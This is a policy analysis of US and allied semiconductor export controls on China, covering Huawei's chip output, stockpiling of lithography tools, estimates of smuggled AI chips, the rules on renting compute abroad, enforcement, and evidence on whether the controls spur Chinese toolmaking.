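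Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 as its foreign HBM ran out. Epoch AI projects that it will nearly double, mainly because Huawei found a use for ordinary memory and had more old stock left. SemiAnalysis had mentioned slower memory as an option but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. The figure of over five million is instead an estimate of what Huawei could make if it had enough HBM for every processor die that Chinese fabs could supply.

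Chinese sources are more optimistic but rarely give comparable figures. In Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing research institute, said that the gap with the frontier "is no longer wide". In Global Times' *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, the economist Liu Gang conceded that advanced manufacturing still lags. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, says that its AI chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, but he gave no sales figures. His claim could well be true without contradicting Epoch AI, since Nvidia now sells very little in China.

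Huawei also announced that it would release its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, in early 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. But at the same event, it admitted that it couldn't meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Releasing a better design sooner improves each chip but doesn't increase the supply of memory or wafers.

### Which control binds most

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) appears to be the tightest limit on Huawei in 2026. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could make over 4.7 million more chips with enough HBM than with Chinese HBM alone. If Epoch AI is right that Huawei found other ways to make 1.5 million, the shortage still prevents the production of about 3.5 million. Five million Ascend 910Cs would be equivalent to 3.8 million H100s, or about 17% of Nvidia's output. On these figures, unlimited HBM would roughly quadruple Huawei's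 compute but still leave it far behind Nvidia.

That calculation assumes that SMIC has processor dies to spare, which depends on whose capacity estimate is right. At 40% yield, a wafer holds enough working dies for about 28 Ascend 950s. The million or so that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would need about 3,000 wafers a month, well within even Nikkei Asia's figure. Five million Ascends would need about 15,000. Huawei says it has sold more than 100 million devices with its own Kirin processors since 2023, which could take roughly another 8,000 wafers a month, for a total of about 23,000. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 60,000 wafers a month would cover that, but 20,000 would not, even if SMIC made no chips for other designers.

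China could be short of both memory and wafers at once. Officials help decide which chip designers get advanced production capacity, and Nikkei Asia's sources say Huawei gets the most support. Huawei may therefore run out of memory first, while smaller companies run out of wafers.

The controls on lithography explain more of the long-run gap. Without EUV, SMIC makes less dense chips at lower yields, and Huawei has to use smaller dies to compensate. The limits on immersion machines have probably prevented much less so far. Patel and colleagues point out that ASML's older NXT:1980i can make 7 nm chips and that Chinese fabs could still buy it. The fabs also stocked up before tighter rules arrived. The immersion limits would matter more if China tried to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month.

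All this depends on the ban on using foreign foundries. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until late 2020 and among the first to use its 5 nm process. If Huawei had been able to remain a customer, TSMC could have made competitive chips for it, even if SMIC had no EUV machines.

China would have had some of these difficulties anyway. Only three companies make HBM in large volumes, and CXMT was not founded until 2016. In late 2026 it still had gaps in yield, equipment and HBM, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). EUV machines would not have been enough for SMIC to match TSMC either, since Samsung has them and has still fallen well behind. Huawei's software is also far less mature than Nvidia's, mostly for reasons unrelated to chipmaking tools.

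The chip controls increased Chinese production in one respect. Blablová and Rahman note that Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls began. If Chinese companies could still buy any Nvidia chip, many would have no reason to order from Huawei, and SMIC might be making fewer AI chips. The estimates of prevented production therefore make sense only as estimates of what the controls on tools, foundries and HBM prevented, given that the ban on Nvidia's best chips was already in place.

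Huawei very likely makes only a few per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia, since large changes to the assumptions barely alter that estimate. It is less certain that HBM is the tightest limit. Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis's figures for Chinese memory production, so the main estimates are not independent, and SemiAnalysis openly campaigns for stricter controls. But Patel and colleagues also cite trade talks in 2025, in which Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM and did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. The total production that the controls have prevented is the least certain figure, because it depends on how well SMIC and CXMT would have done with tools they have never had.

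## How restricted tools, chips and computing power still get through

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese factories supply only about a third of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. The rest comes from foreign chips that Chinese companies bought legally, smuggled in, or now rent in data centres abroad. Even the Chinese-made third depends on foreign chipmaking machines and, in Huawei's case, on processor dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Much of this supply was legal at the time because the rules came late or did not cover it.

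### Buying machines ahead of a rule

A lithography machine can work for decades, so a fab that expects a ban can protect itself for years by ordering early. Chinese customers accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper also cites an estimate that Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough equipment for three years of expansion.

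The controls did not cause all of this buying. ASML said in 2023 that it was filling old orders, because Chinese customers had until then received fewer than half the machines they had asked for. Many of the machines also make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. But Bloomberg's *Trump team questions ASML over fears banned EUV chip machine reached China* reports that the Biden administration was deeply frustrated that ASML had sped up legal shipments of machines the Dutch were about to restrict.

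China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 36% to 19% in early 2026, which Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China* attributes to stricter controls. Stockpiling would also have lowered the share, since a fab that has already bought three years' worth of machines needs fewer new ones.

Governments can limit stockpiling by giving exporters less notice of new controls, as the Dutch did in 2024 when they gave one day. The MATCH Act, which lawmakers introduced in April 2026, leaves Chinese fabs more than a year to buy, because American controls on allied machines could hardly start before late May 2027. In April 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, warned the State Department that ASML planned to begin shipping some DUV machines to China as early as that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip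 Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

### Neighbours, affiliates and parts

When a rule restricts a named company or factory, a related company next door may still be able to buy. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that SMIC had built an enclosed bridge to carry wafers between an advanced Shanghai factory under US restrictions and a neighbouring factory that could buy tools more freely. An official who approved a tool for the second factory could not be sure which factory's chips it would help make.

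Companies can also work closely together without sharing a site. SwaySure, a memory maker that works with Huawei, has been on the Entity List since 2024, but Bloomberg reports that the listing still lets foreign companies do some kinds of business with it. American officials told Bloomberg that ASML was giving SwaySure technical support, but offered no details. The US government could stop such support by applying its stricter rules for Huawei to SwaySure, but has not done so.

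In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any affiliate at least half owned by listed companies. Weeks later, after a trade truce with Beijing, BIS (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, with the option to extend the suspension. Even if the rule returns, an ownership test would miss companies that work together through contracts or at the Chinese government's request.

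Chinese toolmakers also need foreign parts. American rules have restricted supplies to them since 2022, but a Dutch company can sell them general-purpose parts without a licence. This trade is hard to measure because customs records do not separate such parts from other industrial goods. The MATCH Act's restrictions on Chinese toolmakers are meant to stop these sales.

### The alleged EUV machine

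In spring 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML's leaders he was concerned that an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML responded with a document, seen by Bloomberg, that lists 314 machines in operation worldwide and 26 retired ones, with none in China. ASML says that it can detect when a machine loses its connection and that customers cannot move one without its help. Techzine notes that the largest models weigh 180 tonnes each and need regular maintenance by ASML staff.

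Other senior officials told Bloomberg that ASML had shipped China equipment for transporting EUV machines, as well as components that could go into them. They refused to show any proof and would not say whether they had evidence of a complete machine. ASML denies having shipped anything "specially designed" for EUV. Both claims about the components could be true, because a general-purpose part may fit an EUV machine without being designed for one.

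SMIC's chips are evidence that it has no working EUV machine in production. Its most advanced process still relies on quadruple patterning, which a fab with EUV would have little reason to use. The chips would not reveal a single machine kept in a laboratory for Chinese engineers to study, but without published evidence, the allegation is weak.

### Smuggled chips

AI servers are much easier to smuggle than lithography machines. The largest court case concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a senior vice president, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to divert servers to China. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction,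 and at least $510 million worth went to China. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says the men broke its rules.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the other very large case. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing processors may have gone to China, but the difference between the counts doesn't show where they went. The US government has opened a criminal investigation. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that traces illicit trade through public records, found that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China.

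Most of the other documented cases are far smaller. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s. C4ADS found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports a larger case against the owner of a California technology company.

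Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the public allegations and gets about 280,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of that, so the total depends heavily on two cases that no court has decided.

Epoch AI accounts for undetected smuggling in two ways. The first divides the number of chips in known cases by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists are likely to have found. If half of the alleged chips, about 140,000 H100-equivalents, really reached China, and those are a quarter of the true total, the total is 560,000. If they are a tenth, it is 1.4 million, and if they are four-fifths, it is 175,000. Epoch AI's central guess is about a quarter, partly because authorities catch roughly that share of tax evasion, though the share for chip smuggling could easily be different.

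The second calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It follows a method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and estimated from the sellers' claims that they had about 100,000 H100s in stock. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable, and dealers have reason to exaggerate.

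Epoch AI estimates that a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk estimates 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and its *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. These estimates agree partly because they share a method, and ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Super Micro case became public.

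Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as the two countries counting goods in transit differently. If smuggled AI servers explain it, they carried the computing power of about 180,000 Nvidia H100 chips through Malaysia alone, assuming the server prices in the Super Micro case.

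Smuggling has probably brought China several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that this is around a third of the compute located in China, but Nvidia will ship as much about every 11 days in 2026. Smuggled chips are also worth somewhat less to their buyers because Nvidia refuses to service them.

### Dies from TSMC and memory from Korea

Huawei also obtained foreign components for its own chips. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, which American rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. By then TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, but the United States put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

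Officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies used in Huawei's Ascend 910C. Each 910C uses two, so that is enough for about a million chips before losses in packaging. A million 910Cs would have about as much computing power as 770,000 H100s, which is more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all chip smuggling. A single failure to check a customer may therefore have given China as much computing power as years of smuggling.

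The United States responded with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI processor unless a trusted party shows otherwise. At first, that party could be an approved designer, or a factory or packaging company that vouched for the finished chip. A further rule in November 2026 removed some of these options for designers from China and other restricted countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these designers now generally need approved or authorised status themselves.

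Huawei had time to stockpile high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before export limits took effect. The press reported that Washington was considering limits months before BIS imposed them in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), and the HBM rules took effect only at the end of that December. SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had obtained about 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. This stock is running out, and newly smuggled HBM replaces only a small part of it.

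### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia can use them without bringing them into China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the controls on China tightened, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. One of the largest projects is in the Malaysian state of Johor, where ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses a cluster of chips with the American cloud provider Oracle.

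Until November 2026 most lawyers thought renting computing power to Chinese companies was legal. A 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not mention rental. BIS had previously advised that a company selling computing capacity exports nothing to its customer. In May 2025 BIS warned that training AI models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a forbidden military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but it did not impose a general ban.

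The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million points of processing power, measured by the score BIS uses to decide which chips to restrict. That is about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. Linked data centres count together towards the limit. The rule also covers chips already installed, so a data centre that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs permission too.

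Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts computing that a company uses only to recommend products or videos, and ByteDance does a great deal of such computing. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

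Suppliers have to ask whether a data centre's customers are Chinese-owned, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. This gives the United States a way to get information about a market it previously knew little about.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. BIS now says, however, that the 2023 rule covered rental all along. The AI Overwatch Act would help because it also covers overseas rental. The new rule regulates what companies do with chips after export, so it is also unclear how far it can reach chips that have never left the United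 States.

Estimates of how much US computing power China rents are very rough. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts those that their owners do not rent out and those that American AI companies use. This leaves about 9 million, which is an upper limit because it assumes that no other customer rents any. Press reports of actual deals add up to about 670,000, which King thinks is closer to the truth. ChinaTalk's estimate is about a million.

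### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk's estimates cover the total that Chinese companies had acquired or could rent at about the start of 2026.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total | Change during 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% | US allowed H200 sales, but Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed chips |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% | More prosecutions; volume unknown |
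| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% | Huawei alone adds about 880,000, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| Overseas rental | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% | Large rentals need a US licence from November |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% | |

The domestic figure includes Huawei chips with dies from TSMC, so China's factories contributed less than that figure. Measuring chips by peak arithmetic speed also undervalues the H20, which made up about half of the legal imports. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running a finished model.

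A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese companies seem to need, also came to 2.8 million. ChinaTalk calculated that the companies needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that they use only 20% of their total capacity at any time. Assuming 30% instead would lower the estimate to 1.9 million, so the match between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

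Legal imports could still become the largest source. The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 exports lets a company ship China up to half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers, according to the Federal Register. King cites reports of a further limit of 75,000 chips per Chinese customer. Since an H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, six customers buying their full allowance would nearly match all of China's earlier legal imports. How many chips arrive this way depends mainly on decisions in Washington and Beijing.

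Unlike the other sources, overseas rental does not give China possession of the chips. If a government or a data centre ends the contract, the Chinese customer loses the compute at once. The United States therefore has a way to cut off rented compute, while chips already in China will keep running until they wear out.

### How much enforcement can catch

BIS has few staff to monitor all of this. In 2025 it reportedly had one export control officer abroad for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Under the second Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. But prosecution is slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it with Singapore's authorities in June 2025. When the US government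 announced the criminal investigation in late 2026, it named no charges.

Inspections can fail as well. The FBI alleges that the defendants in the Super Micro case set up fake equipment to satisfy auditors. A visit also shows only where the chips are that day, and the owner may move them later.

Customs data help investigators decide where to look. The Malaysian figures showed a discrepancy that no inspector would have seen from inside a single data centre, but they were published too late to stop the shipments and don't identify the smugglers. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia now plans to require data centres to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use. Power use is a useful check because a data centre that has secretly sent half its chips elsewhere should use much less electricity.

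The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or monitor inventories. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip in Johor can respond to a server in Singapore in about a millisecond. A chip in Guangzhou, some 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip, and no software can make the signal go faster. The method can show that a chip is not where its owner says it is, though it cannot give an exact address.

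Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Eastland reports that in late November or early December 2026, Nvidia announced it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia software that can report chips' locations for government audits. Regular reports would deter large-scale diversion more than occasional inspections do, because they would reveal a missing shipment within days. They would not help find chips that smugglers have already moved. Nor would they limit rental, since a rented chip in Johor is still where it is supposed to be. To limit rental, the United States has to rely on data centres to check their customers.

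### Whether Europe has "no leakage"

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, claimed there was "no leakage" while arguing against the MATCH Act. At the same event, he made the more defensible claim that Europe's controls are "effective," according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*.

It may well be true that no restricted European lithography machine has reached China illegally, since no proven case has come to light. ASML makes a few hundred large machines a year and its engineers visit them regularly, whereas Nvidia ships millions of chips and never sees most of them again. Europe's better record is therefore due more to how easy its machines are to track than to the quality of its enforcement.

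Know-how is harder to contain, and some has leaked. ASML disclosed in 2023 that a former employee in China had taken confidential data, and said this might have broken export rules. In 2025 a court in Rotterdam sent a Russian engineer to prison for passing files from ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP to Russia.

Šefčovič's claim does not address the legal sales that mainly concern the MATCH Act's supporters. Chinese fabs bought most of their DUV machines from ASML openly, either before the rules changed or with licences. ASML's sales of unlisted parts to organisations linked to China's defence industry were also legal. More customs officers would not have stopped any of these sales. The Dutch government would have to list more goods or refuse more licences to stop them.

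## Whether restriction speeds up China's own toolmaking

Critics of broad bans, such as Christophe Fouquet of ASML, argue that shutting out foreign machines guarantees Chinese toolmakers customers they would otherwise have lost to better competitors. Chinese toolmakers have grown since the controls began, but no one can observe whether they grew faster than they would have without the controls, as the critics' argument requires. The controls bring these companies more customers but also make their machines harder to build. Until October 2022, foreign companies could generally sell them critical components and expert advice, as Gregory Allen explains in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. American rules have since cut off much of that help.

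### What Beijing wanted before the controls

Allen's main reply to the critics is that China was already trying to replace foreign tools. A government plan from 2006 called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. In 2015 a more detailed roadmap set goals with deadlines, including making immersion machines in China before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The current era of chip controls began only in April 2018, when Washington cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American chips.

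Allen also collected the research spending of China's eight largest listed toolmakers. It grew very fast before and after the controls, but somewhat more slowly after 2021, which suggests that the 2022 controls did not set off a boom. But Chinese fabs were stockpiling foreign machines in those years, which may have temporarily reduced demand for local ones.

The controls probably did help persuade fabs to buy worse machines, though, since Beijing's ambitions alone had not been enough. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain because it feared American controls, although no significant one applied to it at the time. The campaign occupied more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers.

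Allen accepts that the early controls made Chinese companies and officials more eager for local tools. He suggests that by 2022 they could hardly have become more eager, so later controls mostly added obstacles. If he is right, the first controls may have helped Chinese toolmakers, but the MATCH Act would help them much less. But *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by Allen's own think tank, CSIS, concludes that the controls are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more urgent push for autonomy.

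### Which tools China can now make

The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, puts the share higher, at 35% in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier. Wang may be counting machines rather than sales value. If a fab buys 35 Chinese machines at $2 million each and 65 foreign ones at $4 million each, Chinese suppliers account for 35% of the machines but only 21% of the sales value.

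The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tracks China's share of world sales by type of tool. The table combines CSET's 2025 analysis with an update by Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026) in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*.

| Tool | What it does | Main Chinese makers | Change in China's share of world sales, 2019–2024 | Share in 2025 |
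|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical mechanical planarization | Flattens the wafer between layers | Hwatsing | +8 points | 12.6% |
| Etch and clean | Cuts the pattern into the material and removes residue | Naura, AMEC | +6 points | 10.2% |
| Deposition | Adds thin films | Naura, Piotech, AMEC | +6 points | 9.8% |
| Lithography | Prints the pattern | SMEE | Close to zero | 0.2% |

These shares look small because they include sales in countries where Chinese toolmakers sell little. By Allen's count, Chinese companies had 3.2% of world sales in 2023 but three times that share, 9.6%, of sales in China. At the same ratio, 10.2% of world sales in etch and clean would be about 31% of the Chinese market. VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc vượt mục tiêu tự chủ thiết bị bán dẫn* gives a higher local share for etching and deposition tools, above 40%.

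China has done best with the simpler machines, such as those that flatten wafers. Even within deposition, it had less than 1% of the 2024 market for the most precise type, which lays down films one layer of atoms at a time. Yole Group adds that inspection and measurement tools also lag. China has made the least progress in lithography, where foreign governments imposed the earliest and strictest controls. This is weak evidence against the critics, because governments chose to control lithography for being so hard to copy, and China would probably have lagged there anyway.

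Allen makes a similar comparison with other industries, noting that China came to dominate solar panels and the machines for making them without American controls to spur it. It also built a strong electric-car industry, partly by supplying Tesla's factory in Shanghai. Foreign companies can train future competitors by selling to and working with them, so keeping trade open would not necessarily have kept Chinese toolmakers weak.

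In late 2024 Allen found that Chinese toolmakers still sold almost entirely to fabs making older chips, which could mostly still buy foreign machines despite the controls. These fabs may have bought Chinese tools because they feared further controls, or because Beijing rewarded them for it. The government backs its 50% rule for local equipment with purchase subsidies of up to 15%, VietNamNet reports. Beijing stepped up this campaign after 2022, so some of its effect may also be due to the controls.

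The toolmakers' profitability has not kept pace with their growth. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased revenue by 13.9% to 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but that gross margins mostly failed to keep up. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* blames Chinese companies undercutting each other. In Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*, the secretary-general of the Chinese toolmakers' association describes dozens of companies selling much the same products. Industry insiders in the same article credit the restrictions with hastening growth, but splitting the protected market among dozens of companies leaves each with less money for research,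 though mergers could change that.

### Immersion machines made in Shanghai

In July 2026 a single unnamed source told Reuters that China had begun mass-producing its own immersion DUV machines (Potkin, *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). The maker is Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. The Information, a technology news site, had reported plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT among the first customers.

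Even if Aishengna meets both targets, its 25 machines would equal only about 7% of the roughly 340 DUV machines that Chinese fabs are thought to own. Reuters' source also said the machines needed further testing and were far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that it is hard to tell from a handful of machines whether they can stay accurate and fast over thousands of wafers.

Aishengna dates from August 2023, a few weeks after the Dutch published their first limits on immersion machines. The timing fits the critics' argument, although SMEE had been working on lithography long before. Poor immersion machines could still be useful to China. A fab could use them for a chip's less demanding layers and save its ASML machines for the finest ones. If foreign governments stopped all sales, even a slow Chinese machine would be better than none.

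### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The team includes former ASML engineers, who work under false names. The prototype was completed in early 2025 and fills nearly a whole factory floor. By December it had generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

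A machine that makes EUV light is still far from one that a chip factory would want to use. First, it needs to make enough light. Suppose a production machine takes 15 seconds to expose each wafer and 10 seconds to move and align it, so it prints 144 wafers an hour. With a tenth of the light, each exposure takes 150 seconds, and output falls to about 22 wafers an hour.

Even the best EUV mirrors absorb about 30% of the light that hits them, so after 11 reflections between the source and the wafer, only about 2% (0.7¹¹) is left. If each mirror reflected 65% instead of 70%, less than 1% would be left, and the machine would need a source more than twice as powerful for the same output. The mirrors must also be smooth to a fraction of a nanometre, or they blur the pattern. Reuters' sources said the prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because of its optics, as the researchers had struggled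 to get mirrors comparable to those Zeiss makes.

The machine then has to place each pattern accurately. Fabs use EUV for a chip's finest layers and DUV for many of the others, so an EUV machine's patterns must line up with those printed by other machines. An alignment error that hardly matters in a laboratory can ruin most of the chips on a production wafer.

Finally, the machine has to keep running. The tin that the light source vaporises can contaminate the mirrors. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that China would have made meaningful progress once its source was powerful, reliable and clean enough. In the example above, a machine that prints 144 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time averages about 130 an hour, while one that prints 22 and runs 30% of the time averages about 7, before counting chips lost to poor overlay.

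ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers first sold chips made with EUV in 2019. China should need less time, since it knows which approach works and has hired people who helped develop it. But China's prototype contains parts salvaged from old ASML machines and, according to two sources, restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The Shenzhen team can assemble one machine from such parts, but building many would require Chinese suppliers or much more smuggling. If China makes working chips in 2030, large-scale production would therefore probably start some years into the 2030s.

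The prototype can support either side of the argument. China began recruiting chip experts abroad in 2019, the year the Dutch let ASML's EUV licence lapse, and it is doubtful whether Beijing would have spent as much on copying a machine that SMIC could order. But Reuters' sources said that the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years. The 2015 roadmap offers a rough check. China began making immersion machines more than a year after the roadmap's deadline, and having a working EUV machine by 2030 would be a good result. Official targets are often too optimistic, so missing them doesn't prove that the controls slowed China down, but China is not ahead of the plans it made before the controls existed.

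### What happened to companies that lost access

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of a control by comparing the companies it affected with similar companies it didn't. If patent applications rise by 60% in the affected group and by 40% in the other, they attribute the 20-point difference to the control. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if applications would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the control.

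*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of certain goods with military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories but dropped 18 before the rule took effect, which provided an unusually good comparison group. The paper compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones, covering 10,382 companies up to 2013.

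The affected companies' imports of the restricted goods from all foreign suppliers fell by 55%. Their research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%, relative to the comparison group. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods increased their patent applications in related technologies by 361%, but from a tiny base, so the increase amounts to about one extra application a year for every 14 suppliers. The economists had to infer who supplied whom from 2014 tax records, so their sample may include companies that became suppliers because of the rule.

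When Liu and colleagues matched the companies more closely, the increase in patents was still statistically significant, but the increase in research spending was not. The affected companies sold slightly less than the others. This study is the best evidence that export controls can stimulate Chinese innovation, but it covers a wide range of industrial goods, and replacing an electrical component is much easier than replacing a lithography machine.

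Results for more recent controls are weaker. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, used data from 2015 to 2022 to study Chinese companies that the United States added to the Entity List, matching each to similar companies that were not listed. They found no significant change in research spending. Earlier studies had found that research spending rose relative to companies' assets, but Hayakawa and Yang found that the assets had shrunk. If a company spends 10 million yuan a year on research and its assets fall from 100 million to 80 million, its ratio of research spending to assets rises from 10% to 12.5% with no increase in spending.

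Studies of patents conflict too. Among those that Hayakawa and Yang review, some found that listed companies applied for more patents, one found that they applied for fewer, and one found little change. Few of these companies make chip tools, and data that end in 2022 are of almost no use for judging the controls introduced that October.

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technology fields instead of companies. American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields, relative to other fields. Chinese companies also applied for fewer patents abroad, perhaps because a shrinking American market gave them less reason to innovate. If the critics were right, innovation in restricted fields would have increased, so the drop in Chinese applications is mild evidence against them. However, companies worried about sanctions might also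 have stopped filing patents abroad without innovating less.

The critics also claim that lost sales leave Western companies with less money for research. Andreas Schumacher tested this in CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, using 30 large chip companies from the United States and allied countries. Companies affected by the October 2022 controls spent 68% more on research in the following two years than in the previous two, compared with 27% more for unaffected companies. Schumacher thinks the AI boom may explain the difference, since the controls covered the products that were selling best. The controls did not visibly reduce Western research while demand was soaring, but a ban on most sales to China during a slump could.

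### The Soviet bloc under CoCom

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Schumacher notes that its list included transistors by the mid-1950s. The Soviet Union never caught up in chips, even though its toolmakers had customers who could not buy elsewhere and a government determined to catch up, the same advantages critics say controls now give Chinese toolmakers.

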